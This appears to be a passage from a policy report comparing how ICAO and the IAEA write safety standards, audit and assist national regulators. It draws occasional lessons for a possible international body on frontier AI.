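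Joint nominations reduce the cost, but they work best among states with similar rules and some trust in one another, such as the Nordic and Baltic countries. A shared commissioner needs advice from seven authorities instead of one, which may be an advantage because together they will know more than any one of them.

### How the IAEA revised its reactor design rules

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the IAEA reviewed its safety requirements and decided to amend five. One was SSR-2/1, which covers the design of nuclear power plants. Among other changes to it, the IAEA asked designers to provide connections for mobile equipment, such as pumps and generators, that staff could bring to the plant in an emergency.

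An IAEA standard starts as an outline, called a document preparation profile, which explains why the agency needs the text, what it will cover and when each stage should be finished. The Secretariat prepares the outline and sends it to the relevant specialist committees and then to the Commission on Safety Standards, which decides whether drafting should begin. The Commission thus controls the agenda much as its counterpart in Montréal does. It also plans further ahead. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025), the Commission has been working on a long-term plan for the standards, including texts on the border between safety and security.

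The IAEA has five safety committees, for nuclear safety, radiation safety, waste safety, transport safety, and emergency preparedness and response. A sixth, for nuclear security guidance, takes part when a draft concerns theft or sabotage. Governments nominate their members, and the Secretariat appoints them. The Director General appoints the Commission on Safety Standards, whose members are senior officials responsible for nuclear regulation in their own countries. They are therefore much closer to their governments than ICAO's commissioners are meant to be.

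The Secretariat writes the draft with outside specialists it invites to Vienna, so agency staff have a good deal of influence over who does the drafting. The committees review the draft, and then every member state has 120 days to comment. The Secretariat must answer the comments, usually in a table that marks each one as accepted, accepted with changes, or rejected with a reason. The revised draft returns to the committees for a second review and then goes to the Commission, which endorses it if satisfied. The committees and the Commission try to work by consensus.

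The last step depends on the kind of standard. The IAEA has a short text of fundamental principles, a small set of requirements, which use "shall", and a much larger number of guides, which use "should" and recommend how to meet the requirements. The 35-state Board of Governors approves the principles and the requirements. The Director General can issue a guide without the Board's approval. SSR-2/1 is a requirement, so the Board had to approve its amendments, which it did in 2015. The agency published the revised standard in 2016, about five years after the accident.

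Much of the practical detail regulators use is in the guides, which never go before the Board. A government that disagrees with a guide therefore has to persuade others during the comment period or in a committee. Otherwise it can ignore the guide, unless it wants the agency's help with a project.

### Board seats for the most advanced members

The IAEA's founders made technical strength a criterion for seats on the Board of Governors in Article VI of the agency's Statute. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials", such as uranium. The Statute divides the world into eight areas, and the Board also designates the most advanced member in any area not represented among the ten. In practice this gives 13 designated seats. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote,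 elects the other 22 so that all regions have a share.

Even the United States has to win a vote of all ICAO member states to sit on the ICAO Council. At the IAEA, the states already on the Board decide which countries count as most advanced in nuclear technology, and the Statute does not specify how to measure this. They could consider the number of reactors, the quality of research, or the amount of uranium a country mines. Diplomats usually settle the list within their regions beforehand, and the same large nuclear states reappear year after year. A 1999 amendment would enlarge the Board to 43 seats, but too few members have accepted it for it to take effect.

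The IAEA therefore protects its leading states' seats more firmly than ICAO does, but a seat on its Board gives a state less power over safety standards than a seat on ICAO's Council. Designated members hold 13 of the 35 Board seats, short of the simple majority that most Board decisions need. The Board also considers only the principles and requirements, generally after years of work elsewhere. ICAO's Council votes on every amendment to an annex, and its vote creates obligations for governments.

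A clause like Article VI would be awkward to write for frontier AI. If "most advanced" meant the states whose companies build the leading models, the United States and China would qualify, but it would be hard to agree on the next eight. If it meant the governments that can test such models, Britain would rank near the top and China's position would be uncertain. In 1957 governments controlled most atomic technology, so "most advanced" could describe both a state's industry and the state's own knowledge of it.

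### Who does the drafting

There appears to be no public count of members by country across ICAO's 19 technical panels. *ANC Technical Panels* describes what each panel does but does not give the nationality of its members or chair. Some individual panels publish more. ICAO's *Dangerous Goods Panel (DGP)* (2025) lists members by nominating state, with an employer and address for each. The members from Argentina, Australia and Brazil all work for their national aviation authorities, and the Australian is a dangerous goods inspector. This supports the usual account of how ICAO works, in which people who enforce rules at home also write the international ones, but the evidence covers only one panel.

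The same panel's papers can help identify who writes first drafts. ICAO's *Detailed Agenda* (2025) for an October 2025 meeting lists the person or state that presented each document. The leader of a task force set up by the panel presented several papers on battery-powered mobility aids, such as electric wheelchairs. Another item concerned an amendment to clarify what states must do to oversee the transport of dangerous goods, which is the kind of rule that weak authorities have most reason to read closely. A researcher could count presenters by country across several years of these agendas, but this would be an imperfect measure of authorship because a task force leader may be presenting text that other members wrote.

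African states have tried to increase their contribution by preparing together. They submitted 16 working and information papers to the 2025 Assembly, with daily coordination by the African Union and two regional aviation groups, according to African Pilot's *Why it Matters*. Assembly papers can start new work or change priorities, as an Assembly request did for the language rule, but submitting one does not give a state a place on the panel that settles the wording.

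The IAEA normally lists the contributors to drafting and review at the back of each standard, with their employers or countries. A researcher could use these lists to count the contributors from states with large nuclear industries, but nobody seems to have published such a count for the whole series. The lists also do not show whether a person attended one meeting or wrote half the text.

States' comments on drafts would be the best evidence of who shapes the standards, but the public record is thin for both organisations. Neither appears to publish figures on how many states reply to a typical draft, which regions they come from, or attendance by region. The IAEA's tables of comments would be especially useful, because they record what a state wanted and whether it got it. With a full set for ten or twenty standards, researchers could test whether the Secretariat accepts comments from experienced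 states more often than those from other states. Even a large difference might only mean that regulators with operating reactors send better comments.

Large aviation states hold far more places on ICAO's Commission than their share of ICAO's membership would suggest. It is unknown whether they also prevail when other states disagree. For the IAEA, even the distribution of committee seats is hard to establish from public sources.

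### Experience and self-interest

There is a good practical case for letting experienced states write the first draft. They have seen equipment fail in ways that nobody predicted, and their regulators know which requirements an inspector can check. Sometimes only they have the necessary information. For example, ICAO's Navigation Systems Panel writes standards for satellite navigation, including the American GPS, the Russian GLONASS, the European Galileo and the Chinese BeiDou. Only the owners of these systems can describe exactly how their signals behave and what changes they plan, so a panel without them could not produce a usable standard.

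The same panel shows why other states might worry. Each owner presumably wants ICAO to recognise its own system on good terms, because airlines and equipment makers will then be more willing to use it. The four owners compete and can check one another's claims, which gives a country without satellites some protection. It would have less if all the experts came from one country or had worked for the same company. Frontier AI falls between these cases, because American and Chinese developers compete but few governments can check what either side's experts claim.

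A dispute at the IAEA after Fukushima is a harder test. In 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have turned a safety objective into a binding treaty duty. New plants would have to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to limit long-term contamination outside the site. The same objective would guide improvements to existing plants, which was the more expensive part because a finished reactor is much harder to change than a design.

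The United States opposed the amendment, arguing that ratification would take years and could leave some parties under the new text and others under the old. It also had about a hundred operating reactors, most of them designed before 1980, whose owners might have faced demands for costly upgrades. At a diplomatic conference in February 2015, governments could not agree on an amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The declaration contains much of what Switzerland wanted, but it is not legally binding, and for existing plants it calls only for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable".

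The United States was probably acting partly to protect its nuclear industry, but its argument about delay was serious. ICAO waited ten years to add two commissioners, which suggests how long a more contentious amendment might take, and the IAEA's 1999 amendment has taken even longer. A declaration could apply to every state at once. Safety experts can also disagree in good faith about how much to spend on an old reactor that may close in fifteen years.

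Switzerland had plenty of expertise. It had five reactors and an experienced regulator, and it already expected operators to keep improving their plants. It lost because the conference needed broad agreement and a state with about a quarter of the world's reactors would not agree. Training or travel money for the Swiss delegation would have made no difference. In this dispute, the stronger state's influence came mainly from how much the treaty needed its participation. An AI body would face the same problem with the United States and China, however well it trained everyone else.

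The technical route was rather more successful. The revised SSR-2/1, which was passing through the committees in the same years, included several of the lessons from Fukushima. It also states that applying every requirement to existing plants might not be practicable. The owners of old reactors got some relief there too, although in this case for an obvious engineering reason.

On balance, it makes sense for experienced states to draft the technical core of a standard and for other states to focus their comments on its deadlines, exemptions and treatment of existing equipment. Self-interest is most likely to affect those last three parts, as the arguments over old reactors and the timetable for the language rule suggest, and a competent official can often judge them without a laboratory.

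## How ICAO audits and helps weak aviation authorities

Once ICAO's Council adopts a standard, national authorities have to apply it, and many struggle to do so. ICAO has audited those authorities since 1999. By the end of 2024 it had examined 187 of its 193 member states, which on average gave satisfactory answers to about two thirds of its questions. Scores have risen over the past decade, most of all in Africa. But states have improved much faster at writing rules and training plans than at making airlines and airports fix safety problems.

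### How an audit works

ICAO created the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) in response to a rise in accidents in the late 1980s and 1990s, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. An earlier ICAO scheme had covered only states that volunteered, as the IAEA's review missions still do. The first universal audits covered personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. ICAO added accident investigation, air navigation and aerodromes in 2005. Since 2013 it has monitored states continuously, with governments updating their records online between visits. ICAO chooses which states to visit next based on their past results, air traffic volume and progress on known problems.

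The auditors examine the national authority, not its airlines. ICAO divides a state's oversight system into eight "critical elements". Five concern what the state sets up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with enough staff and money, qualified technical personnel, and guidance and tools for inspectors. The other three concern what the authority does: licensing and certifying people and companies, keeping them under surveillance, and making sure they resolve safety problems.

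Auditors assess these elements using a standard list of protocol questions, which had 790 entries in the 2020 edition. Each question belongs to one critical element and one subject area, such as aerodromes. If a state can't produce enough evidence of compliance, the auditors issue a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory". A state can skip questions that don't apply to it, such as those on aircraft manufacturing if it builds no aircraft.

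Effective implementation (EI) is the percentage of applicable questions that a state answers satisfactorily:

EI = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

The 2024 edition has eight questions on qualified technical staff for overseeing aerodromes, such as whether the authority has a proper training programme for its aerodrome inspectors. If all eight apply and a state satisfies four, its EI for that topic is 4 ÷ 8, or 50 per cent. If only seven apply, the same four answers give it 57 per cent. The average for Asia and the Pacific rose from 33.17 per cent in 2017 to 49.12 per cent in 2026, equivalent to just under four satisfactory answers out of eight (ICAO, 2026).

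The 2020 edition had only seven questions on this topic, so a small change to the list can move a state's score. A state that satisfied four of them and failed the new eighth question would drop from 57 to 50 per cent without changing anything at home.

### What follows a finding

After an ordinary finding, the state writes a corrective action plan, carries it out and uploads the evidence. ICAO checks the evidence at its headquarters or sends a validation mission. It changes the answer to "satisfactory" only when the state has dealt with every deficiency in the finding.

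A "significant safety concern" is much more serious. ICAO raises one when a state creates an immediate risk to international aviation by letting an airline or another approved organisation keep operating below the minimum requirements. It first warns the government and gives it a short time to respond. If the problem remains, ICAO informs the other member states and eventually the public. ICAO can't ground the airline or take over the authority's work, but other governments can use the warning as grounds to restrict flights.

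ICAO (2025) reports that it identified eleven serious safety concerns from 2022 to 2024 and that states resolved five. Nine remained open at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Russia has a large aircraft industry and long experience of regulating aviation, so a serious concern doesn't always mean that a country lacks experts. Liberia had a problem with flight procedures and air navigation, and a shared African programme sent it specialist help. Outside experts can probably help resolve this kind of concern more easily than one that reflects a government's deliberate policy.

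### The scores

ICAO carried out 97 audit programme activities from 2022 to 2024, including full and partial audits, validation missions, off-site checks and 14 workshops. The Council's paper to the 2025 Assembly puts the global average effective implementation (EI) score at 67.71 per cent at the end of that period. ICAO's longer report gives 68.67 per cent and compares results for 159 states that have had at least one activity under continuous monitoring. Neither document explains the difference, which is too small to matter here.

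The average for qualified technical personnel was 63.21 per cent. This element covers minimum qualifications, training and training records. A different element, the state's system and functions, covers whether the authority employs enough people. The average is not the percentage of inspectors who are qualified, or of states that have enough of them.

| Critical element | Average EI, 2014 (%) | Average EI, 2024 (%) |
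|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| State system and functions | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical personnel | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance, tools and information | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Average scores on the first five elements rose by 9.6 points over the decade, and those on the last three by 3.7. A consultant can help write a regulation or a training plan in a few months. Inspecting every airline year after year takes permanent staff, and punishing one that ignores the inspectors may also take political courage, particularly if the government owns the airline. About 40 per cent of states have no working procedure for imposing escalating penalties on airlines that fail to correct problems on time.

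For 2025, ICAO's *Insight* (2026), the programme's newsletter, reports 20 activities, seven postponements, 2,862 new findings and 985 closed ones, but no new global average. Auditors opened almost three findings for each one they closed. A full audit can produce hundreds of findings in two weeks, and a state may need years to resolve them, so this ratio isn't evidence that aviation authorities got worse in 2025.

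The regional averages differ widely. The next table gives the scores for staff and for resolving safety problems, the elements with the largest and smallest global gains.

| ICAO region | Qualified staff, 2014 (%) | Qualified staff, 2024 (%) | Resolving problems, 2014 (%) | Resolving problems, 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and Pacific | 47.6 | 57.1 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 31.3 | 59.8 | 24.0 | 37.6 |
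| Europe and North Atlantic | 56.6 | 67.3 | 69.3 | 70.5 |
| Middle East | 46.5 | 62.5 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| North and Central America and Caribbean | 54.0 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 56.6 |
| South America | 55.2 | 65.7 | 65.1 | 63.9 |
| Western and Central Africa | 34.5 | 61.0 | 28.5 | 35.7 |

By 2024 both African regions had overtaken Asia and the Pacific on qualified staff, but they were still far behind every other region at resolving safety problems.

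### What an average leaves out

The average aerodrome score in Asia and the Pacific was 64.26 per cent in 2026, but few states were near it. Of the region's 39 states and territories, sixteen scored at least 75 per cent, eight scored below 25, and three had no aerodrome score. Singapore scored 100 per cent and Micronesia 0.93. A regional average also gives a small island with a few flights a week about as much weight as China.

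A state's own score can also hide a large gap. Only eight of the 153 aerodrome questions are about qualified staff, so a state that failed all eight and satisfied the rest would still score almost 95 per cent for aerodromes. An authority without trained inspectors would presumably fail many other questions too, but the example shows why the score for each element is more useful than the total.

Many of the scores are old. Brunei's score for aerodromes dates from an audit in 2007, South Korea's from 2008 and Japan's from 2010. ICAO scheduled new audits of Brunei and South Korea for the second half of 2026, and the new head of the audit programme wants to explore time limits on old results. But states often ask to postpone audits, sometimes too late for ICAO to prepare one elsewhere. This isn't limited to states with weak authorities, since Canada also postponed a visit in 2025.

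Another limit of EI is that it measures the oversight system rather than the risk of an accident. An airline may exceed its regulator's safety requirements, or be less safe than its regulator believes. In December 2024 a Jeju Air plane overran the runway at Muan in South Korea and struck a concrete-reinforced mound that supported landing equipment. The crash killed 179 people. South Korea's EI score for aerodromes was 98.25 per cent. One accident can't show that the score was wrong, but it was based on a 2008 audit, so it offered little evidence about that mound in 2024.

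There have been far fewer fatal accidents since 1999 than ICAO estimates there would have been if the best accident rate from 1975 to 1999 had continued as traffic grew. ICAO credits its audits along with better technology and other safety measures, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Airlines were buying safer aircraft in these years regardless of whether ICAO had audited their regulators.

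### Who gets help, and who pays

ICAO began its No Country Left Behind campaign in 2014 to help states apply its standards. The campaign groups many kinds of assistance under one name, including some that ICAO had offered for decades. At a symposium in Marrakech in April 2026, ICAO and its partners reached 39 agreements on building aviation capacity and secured new financial commitments. African Pilot's *GISS 2026 Concludes with Global Commitments to Strengthen Aviation Implementation and Capacity* (2026) doesn't give the amounts.

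Recipient governments pay for most ICAO projects in individual countries, according to the project summaries in ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025*. The summaries usually name the funder but rarely give a budget. Donors and companies paid for studies of sustainable aviation fuel in twelve countries. But ICAO's own funds and volunteer programme supported broad safety oversight projects in only two countries, São Tomé and Príncipe and Belize, and the Belize project was on hold. A rich country with a weak aviation authority can therefore buy help more easily than a poor one.

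The most direct form of help is an expert who works inside the national authority. Saudi Arabia paid for 22 such experts in 2025, in fields from pilot licensing to aviation medicine. Money doesn't always secure an expert. ICAO abandoned its search for a licensing inspector for Oman because the profile was too complex. Some placements also last much longer than planned. Cyprus arranged for two inspectors in 2018 under a one-year project that it has since extended to the end of 2026. These experts can keep oversight going, but they may also let a government put off hiring its own inspectors.

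Angola's civil aviation authority paid for two experts to help it prepare for an audit under ICAO's separate programme on aviation security. ICAO says their work "contributed to a positive outcome" in the audit. This is one of the few projects with a reported result, although ICAO published no scores and was judging its own project. The experts may have improved the result by fixing real weaknesses or mainly by helping the authority present its evidence.

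The project in São Tomé and Príncipe will be a better test of ICAO's help with safety oversight. It began in June 2022 with money from an ICAO fund and followed the audit's structure, with one phase on the first five elements and another on the last three. ICAO planned it for 18 months, but the last field missions took place in March 2025. ICAO then closed the project and set aside the remaining money for more help in 2026. It also scheduled an audit of the country's documents for July 2026. Such an audit can show whether the authority has better rules and procedures, but it gives less evidence of how inspectors use them.

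Training reaches many more countries. In 2025 South Korea funded 194 fellowships for people from 57 countries, and Singapore funded 126 for people from 50. The courses ranged from aerodrome inspection to baggage systems and management, so not every trainee was a safety inspector. ICAO also sells implementation packages, which combine training, guidance and expert support over 20 working days within three months. Jamaica paid for its own package on airport certification, while the United States paid for Saint Lucia's.

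### Sharing inspectors and rules

A small country may never have enough work for a full-time specialist in every field. It can join a regional safety oversight organisation, which writes common rules, trains inspectors and may carry out inspections for several states. The Latin American system has 12 member states and maintains 50 sets of regulations, 13 inspector manuals and more than 70 advisory circulars. A member can adopt these texts instead of drafting its own each time ICAO amends an annex.

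A state that delegates inspections to a regional body keeps its legal responsibility for safety and still needs people who can deal with that body and understand its reports. ICAO therefore began assessing the regional bodies so that governments know how far to trust them. The scheme is voluntary and the regional bodies pay for it. The East African agency completed the first assessment under the revised scheme in October 2024.

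Regional bodies can also run short of staff and money. A programme for China, Mongolia and the two Koreas lost its chief adviser in 2019 and has been suspended since January 2023. In Western and Central Africa, two African Development Bank-backed projects on certifying airports and setting up an accident investigation body were inactive in 2025 for lack of funds.

A project on aerodrome oversight for eight Pacific states has had an even longer pause. It began in 2011 and was meant to last four months. ICAO has extended it to April 2026, but the project had no activity in 2025. Three of its members, Micronesia, Nauru and the Marshall Islands, still have aerodrome scores below 10 per cent, but their last audits took place before the project began, so the scores don't measure its effect.

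### Has assistance raised the scores?

The evidence of success is strongest in Africa. ICAO started a special safety plan for the continent in 2008, and regional bodies, development banks and foreign authorities have also helped. From 2014 to 2024, the score for qualified staff rose by about 27 points in Western and Central Africa and 29 in Eastern and Southern Africa. The other five regions gained between 9 and 16 points, so the general trend evidently does not explain all of Africa's improvement.

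It is much harder to say how much of this improvement ICAO caused. The two African regions started with the lowest scores, so they had the most room to improve and could gain points from basic steps such as adopting a training policy. The plan was also already six years old in 2014, which makes that year a poor baseline. African governments also spent their own money in this period, some for commercial reasons. Kenya, for instance, wanted direct flights to the United States, which required American approval of its aviation authority.

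South America's experience is a reason for caution about regional help. Most countries on the continent belong to a shared oversight system that dates from 2001. Between 2014 and 2024, the region's scores rose on four of the eight elements ICAO audits: regulations, the state's aviation system, qualified staff and guidance. A shared oversight system is good at supplying these. Scores fell slightly on the other four, including surveillance and the resolution of safety problems. The region might have done worse without the shared system, but common manuals evidently didn't ensure that authorities used them well.

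ICAO also compared successive audits of the same state. The score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. The average change across all cases was a gain of 4.94 points. ICAO takes this as evidence that its audits have a positive effect, but the evidence is fairly weak, because the analysis includes no similar states that went without an audit and scores fell in almost 44 per cent of cases. Scores may also rise because authorities learn what auditors want to see. But a lower score may reflect a tougher list of questions, so the falls don't prove that those authorities got worse.

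Assistance has probably helped states build the formal parts of an oversight system, especially in Africa. There is much less evidence that it has made authorities better at using their powers. ICAO could learn more by comparing states that received a particular kind of help with similar states still waiting for it, but it doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

### American and European judgements

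The American FAA began assessing foreign aviation authorities in 1992, seven years before ICAO's universal audits began. Its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme covers countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to do so, or share flight codes with American airlines. The FAA checks whether each country's authority meets ICAO's standards on licensing, operations and airworthiness. If it doesn't, the FAA puts the country in Category 2. That country's airlines can keep their existing routes to the United States, under closer inspection, but they can't add new ones or carry American airlines' codes on their flights.

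The European Union has published an air safety list since 2006. The European Commission, advised by experts from the member states, can ban a single airline or every airline certified by a particular authority. The Commission uses ICAO's audit results and inspections of foreign aircraft at European airports. The airline can make its case before the Commission decides.

ICAO, the FAA and the European Union reached very different judgements about aviation safety oversight in Thailand. ICAO announced a significant safety concern about Thailand in June 2015 and withdrew it in October 2017. The FAA put Thailand in Category 2 in December 2015 and kept it there until April 2025. The European Union examined the situation in 2015 but didn't ban Thai airlines. All three assessed much the same authority against the same international standards, though at different times and for different purposes.

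African governments and airlines have long criticised Europe's list of banned airlines. They argue that banning all of a country's airlines harms well-run airlines along with bad ones, including some that never fly to Europe. They also object that Europe is judging competitors of its own carriers. They would prefer decisions based on ICAO's audits, which treat every state alike.

The usual reply is that a government must protect its own passengers, and that the Chicago Convention doesn't require it to accept foreign certificates that fall below ICAO's minimum standards. This reply is stronger because many ICAO scores are old, and a regulator deciding today whether to admit an airline can hardly rely on an audit from 2010. But the critics are right that commercial interests could influence the decision, and a small country can't credibly threaten to close its airspace to American airlines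 in return.

A strong authority can also misjudge its own industry. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. They had enough expertise and confidence to act without waiting for the FAA, which had certified it. Countries with weaker regulators benefited too, since they could follow either example.

### How many competent regulators ICAO has

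The audits only partly support the idea that ICAO can rely on competent regulators in most countries. About 45 per cent of states can't ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities attract and keep enough qualified staff. Industry and some other government agencies often pay better. More than 55 per cent of states haven't fully carried out training plans for the inspectors who oversee airline operations, and 35 per cent lack an effective way to fund their safety authorities.

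These shortages also affect how standards are made. Auditors have found that some authorities lack an adequate procedure for handling ICAO's state letters about drafts and amendments. Only a little over 60 per cent of audited states have an effective system for identifying and reporting differences between their own rules and ICAO's.

ICAO can nevertheless function with many weak members. It adopted standards for half a century before it began auditing all its members. Most authorities don't have to examine the design of a large airliner from scratch, because they can build on the work of an experienced regulator, such as the American or European one. Weak authorities can borrow inspectors and regulations, and stronger ones can refuse flights they don't trust. This works because there are several dozen reasonably capable authorities, enough to share the work and sometimes to correct one another.

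The audit programme depends on the same group. Eight states and the EU's aviation safety agency lent experts to ICAO for long periods from 2022 to 2024, and 31 states, including Chad, Kenya and Togo, provided experts for shorter ones. A country can therefore have a good auditor even if its authority is weak as a whole. By mid-2026 ICAO had trained more than 110 current auditors in its new questions on safety management. An AI body that wanted to audit national regulators this way would currently have to borrow most of its auditors from two or three governments, or hire them from the companies those regulators are supposed to oversee.

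## How the IAEA helps states build nuclear regulators

The IAEA trains nuclear regulators, sends experts and reviews national authorities when a government asks. It doesn't audit every member's regulator and publish a score, as ICAO does with aviation authorities. The United Arab Emirates combined the IAEA's help with foreign staff and consultants, and its regulator licensed construction of a reactor less than three years after opening. Poorer states get similar courses and missions from the agency but can't buy nearly as much expertise. Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of how much the agency's help has improved any country's regulator.

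### How technical cooperation works

Technical cooperation is the IAEA's programme of training, expert advice and equipment for member states. A government and the agency first agree on a medium-term plan, the country programme framework, which identifies national needs that nuclear technology could help to meet. The government then submits a "programme note" for each project it wants in the next two-year cycle. The IAEA asked for the 2028–2029 notes by 31 May 2026 and advised governments to treat their previous allocation as the reference budget for new national projects. That budget may be too small for a state that has had only a few small farming projects and now wants to build up a regulator.

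Each government names a national liaison officer, who coordinates its requests and helps design the projects. The agency's Secretariat assembles the requests into a programme, which a committee of the Board of Governors examines before the Board approves it. Approval doesn't guarantee money, because the Board can approve projects that have to wait for a donor.

Most of the money comes from the Technical Cooperation Fund, which pays for expert visits, fellowships, courses and equipment. It does not pay the salaries of a national regulator's permanent staff. Each member state has a target share of the Fund, but payment is voluntary. According to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025), the target for that year was €96 million, of which the United States, China and Japan were to provide almost half. Fifty of the 177 members paid nothing, but the Fund still received 95 per cent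 of its target because nearly all the largest contributors paid.

Including donations from outside the Fund, the programme had €135.4 million in 2024. The IAEA's Director General told the Board that it supported 151 countries and territories, 36 of them among the world's least developed. The G-77 and China (2026), a coalition of developing countries, said that payments to the Fund rose to 99.6 per cent of the target in 2025, but total new resources for the programme fell. It also complained that some states delay or refuse equipment shipments, or deny visas to trainees and experts from developing countries.

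Donors who give outside the Fund can choose what they pay for, which can affect who gets help. Malawi received €5.3 million for national projects in 2024, more than any other country, and all but about €0.3 million came from outside the Fund. The G-77 and China argue that such donations can't replace the Fund because countries can't rely on them from one year to the next. This would be especially hard on a regulator that takes ten years to build.

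### How much of the money reaches regulators

Technical cooperation covers far more than nuclear safety, and about half of the spending in 2024 went on health and food.

| Field | Spending in 2024 (€ million) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Health and nutrition | 41.6 | 30.3 |
| Food and agriculture | 28.2 | 20.5 |
| Nuclear knowledge development and management | 22.6 | 16.5 |
| Safety and security | 20.6 | 15.0 |
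| Water and the environment | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| Industrial applications and radiation technology | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Energy | 7.3 | 5.3 |

The figures don't show how much regulators received. A radiotherapy machine or a project to control crop pests may help a country greatly without making its regulator more competent. Safety and security is the closest category to help for regulators, but it also covers other subjects, such as emergency response. Some training for regulators probably comes under nuclear knowledge or energy instead, and the agency pays for other safety work from its regular budget. If regulators had received the whole €20.6 million, it would have come to about €136,000 for each country and territory in the programme. The total is little more than a quarter of the annual budget of Britain's AISI.

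Safety spending seems to have grown somewhat relative to other areas since then. The EU's statement on the following year's report, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026), lists safety and security among the three largest areas of spending in 2025, after health and food.

Medical projects sometimes help regulators too, because governments must agree in writing to follow the IAEA's safety standards in any operation it assists. The IAEA says that when it helps a country expand cancer treatment through its Rays of Hope programme, it also helps the regulator finish new regulations and checks that equipment and procedures meet the standards. A hospital's demand for treatment equipment thus gives the government a reason to improve the regulator.

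The IAEA requires the states it assists to follow its safety standards, but this condition has not always produced a working regulator. A government can promise to follow the standards without employing anyone who can check whether a hospital does. In the 1990s, the agency found that about fifty of the members it was assisting had inadequate arrangements for radiation protection, and it started a large project to correct this.

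Developing countries resist further conditions on technical cooperation. The G-77 and China object to making either nuclear security or alignment with the UN's development goals a requirement. They also hold that nuclear safety "should not hamper" the transfer of nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Their worry is reasonable, because the states that would write new conditions already have the technology and could use those conditions to limit others' access to it. But uncontrolled radiation sources can kill people. In 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, opened a radiotherapy source that a clinic had abandoned, and four people died.

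### The route to a first reactor

A state preparing for or building its first nuclear power plant usually follows the IAEA's Milestones Approach, which has three phases. In Phase 1, the government studies whether it wants nuclear power and what that would commit it to. If it decides to go ahead, it prepares laws, institutions and a site in Phase 2, until it is ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract. In Phase 3, it builds the plant and prepares to run it. The agency lists 19 subjects that need attention in each phase, from finance and the electricity grid to emergency planning and the regulator. It expects the three phases to take about 10 to 15 years in total.

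The IAEA's *Nuclear Newcomers Share Experience as Regulatory Cooperation Forum Implements Strategic Plan* quotes Jean-Rene Jubin, an agency safety officer, as saying that a regulator should ideally be "nearly fully functional" by the end of Phase 2. It can then oversee construction from the beginning. Early oversight matters because builders soon cover foundations and steelwork with concrete, and an inspector who arrives two years later cannot see whether they did the work properly.

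A nuclear regulator needs a law before it can act. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA commented on nuclear legislation from 13 states, and 64 people from 59 states attended its nuclear law course in Vienna. The regulator must then turn the law into detailed rules. The IAEA's *Interregional Training Course on Drafting Regulations for Countries Embarking in Nuclear Power* (2026) describes a two-week course on writing safety regulations for nuclear power plants, scheduled for late 2026 in Addis Ababa. In 2020 the agency also began preparing a detailed roadmap for setting up the safety arrangements for a first reactor, and it was still finishing the roadmap in mid-2025.

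Two kinds of review mission help a government assess its progress. An Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR) covers all 19 subjects. The government assesses itself first, and then agency staff and outside experts visit, question officials and recommend what to do next. An Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission looks at the regulator in more detail. Senior regulators from other countries compare its powers, staff and methods with the IAEA's standards and may go along on an inspection.

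An IRRS team probably learns more about a regulator than ICAO's auditors could from a list of questions, because its members do the same job at home and have several days to discuss it. But the team comes only by invitation and gives no overall score, which makes it hard to compare countries or follow one country over time. The team also cannot stop a government from starting construction with a weak regulator.

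Regulators also help one another through the Regulatory Cooperation Forum, which began in June 2010. Its members include regulators from both established nuclear countries and newcomers. Part of the forum's job is to coordinate offers of help. These can become a burden, since a small authority's experts could easily spend much of their time receiving visitors. Belarus, whose first nuclear power plant began commercial operation in 2021, had projects with the IAEA and the European Commission as well as agreements with 17 countries. Its head of nuclear safety said in the IAEA article that the important thing now was to manage them all so that they worked together.

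### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE published its nuclear energy policy in 2008 and established its regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), in 2009. The government had little nuclear experience but plenty of money. It appointed William Travers, who had been the senior manager of operations at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as FANR's first director general. Many of the early technical staff also came from abroad.

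In December 2009 a consortium led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation won a contract worth about $20 billion to build four reactors at Barakah, based on two already under construction in South Korea, Shin-Kori 3 and 4. The Korean regulator had reviewed that design, and FANR used its safety evaluations, which let FANR concentrate on differences at Barakah, such as blowing sand and warmer seawater for cooling. FANR also hired three technical support organisations in Europe and the United States, which specialise in safety analysis for regulators, to help review the construction licence application.

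According to Raoul Awad, then one of FANR's deputy heads, FANR set the direction and kept the different parts of the review consistent. That is a smaller task than analysing a whole reactor, but consultants can't do it for the regulator. The regulator's own staff have to decide what to ask the consultants, notice when two reports conflict and take responsibility for the licence.

The UAE hosted 11 IAEA missions over about a decade. An infrastructure team came in January 2011 and a regulatory review (IRRS) team that December. In July 2012 the UAE's nuclear regulator, FANR, licensed construction of the first two reactors. Another infrastructure mission followed in 2018, when the first reactor was almost complete. FANR didn't license that reactor to operate until February 2020, and commercial operation began in April 2021.

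Much of the delay after 2018 occurred because the operating company needed more time to train its staff. The delay is some evidence that FANR did not simply approve whatever it received, since each month without a licence cost a state-owned company money. But the company had announced that it wasn't ready, so FANR never had to overrule it in public.

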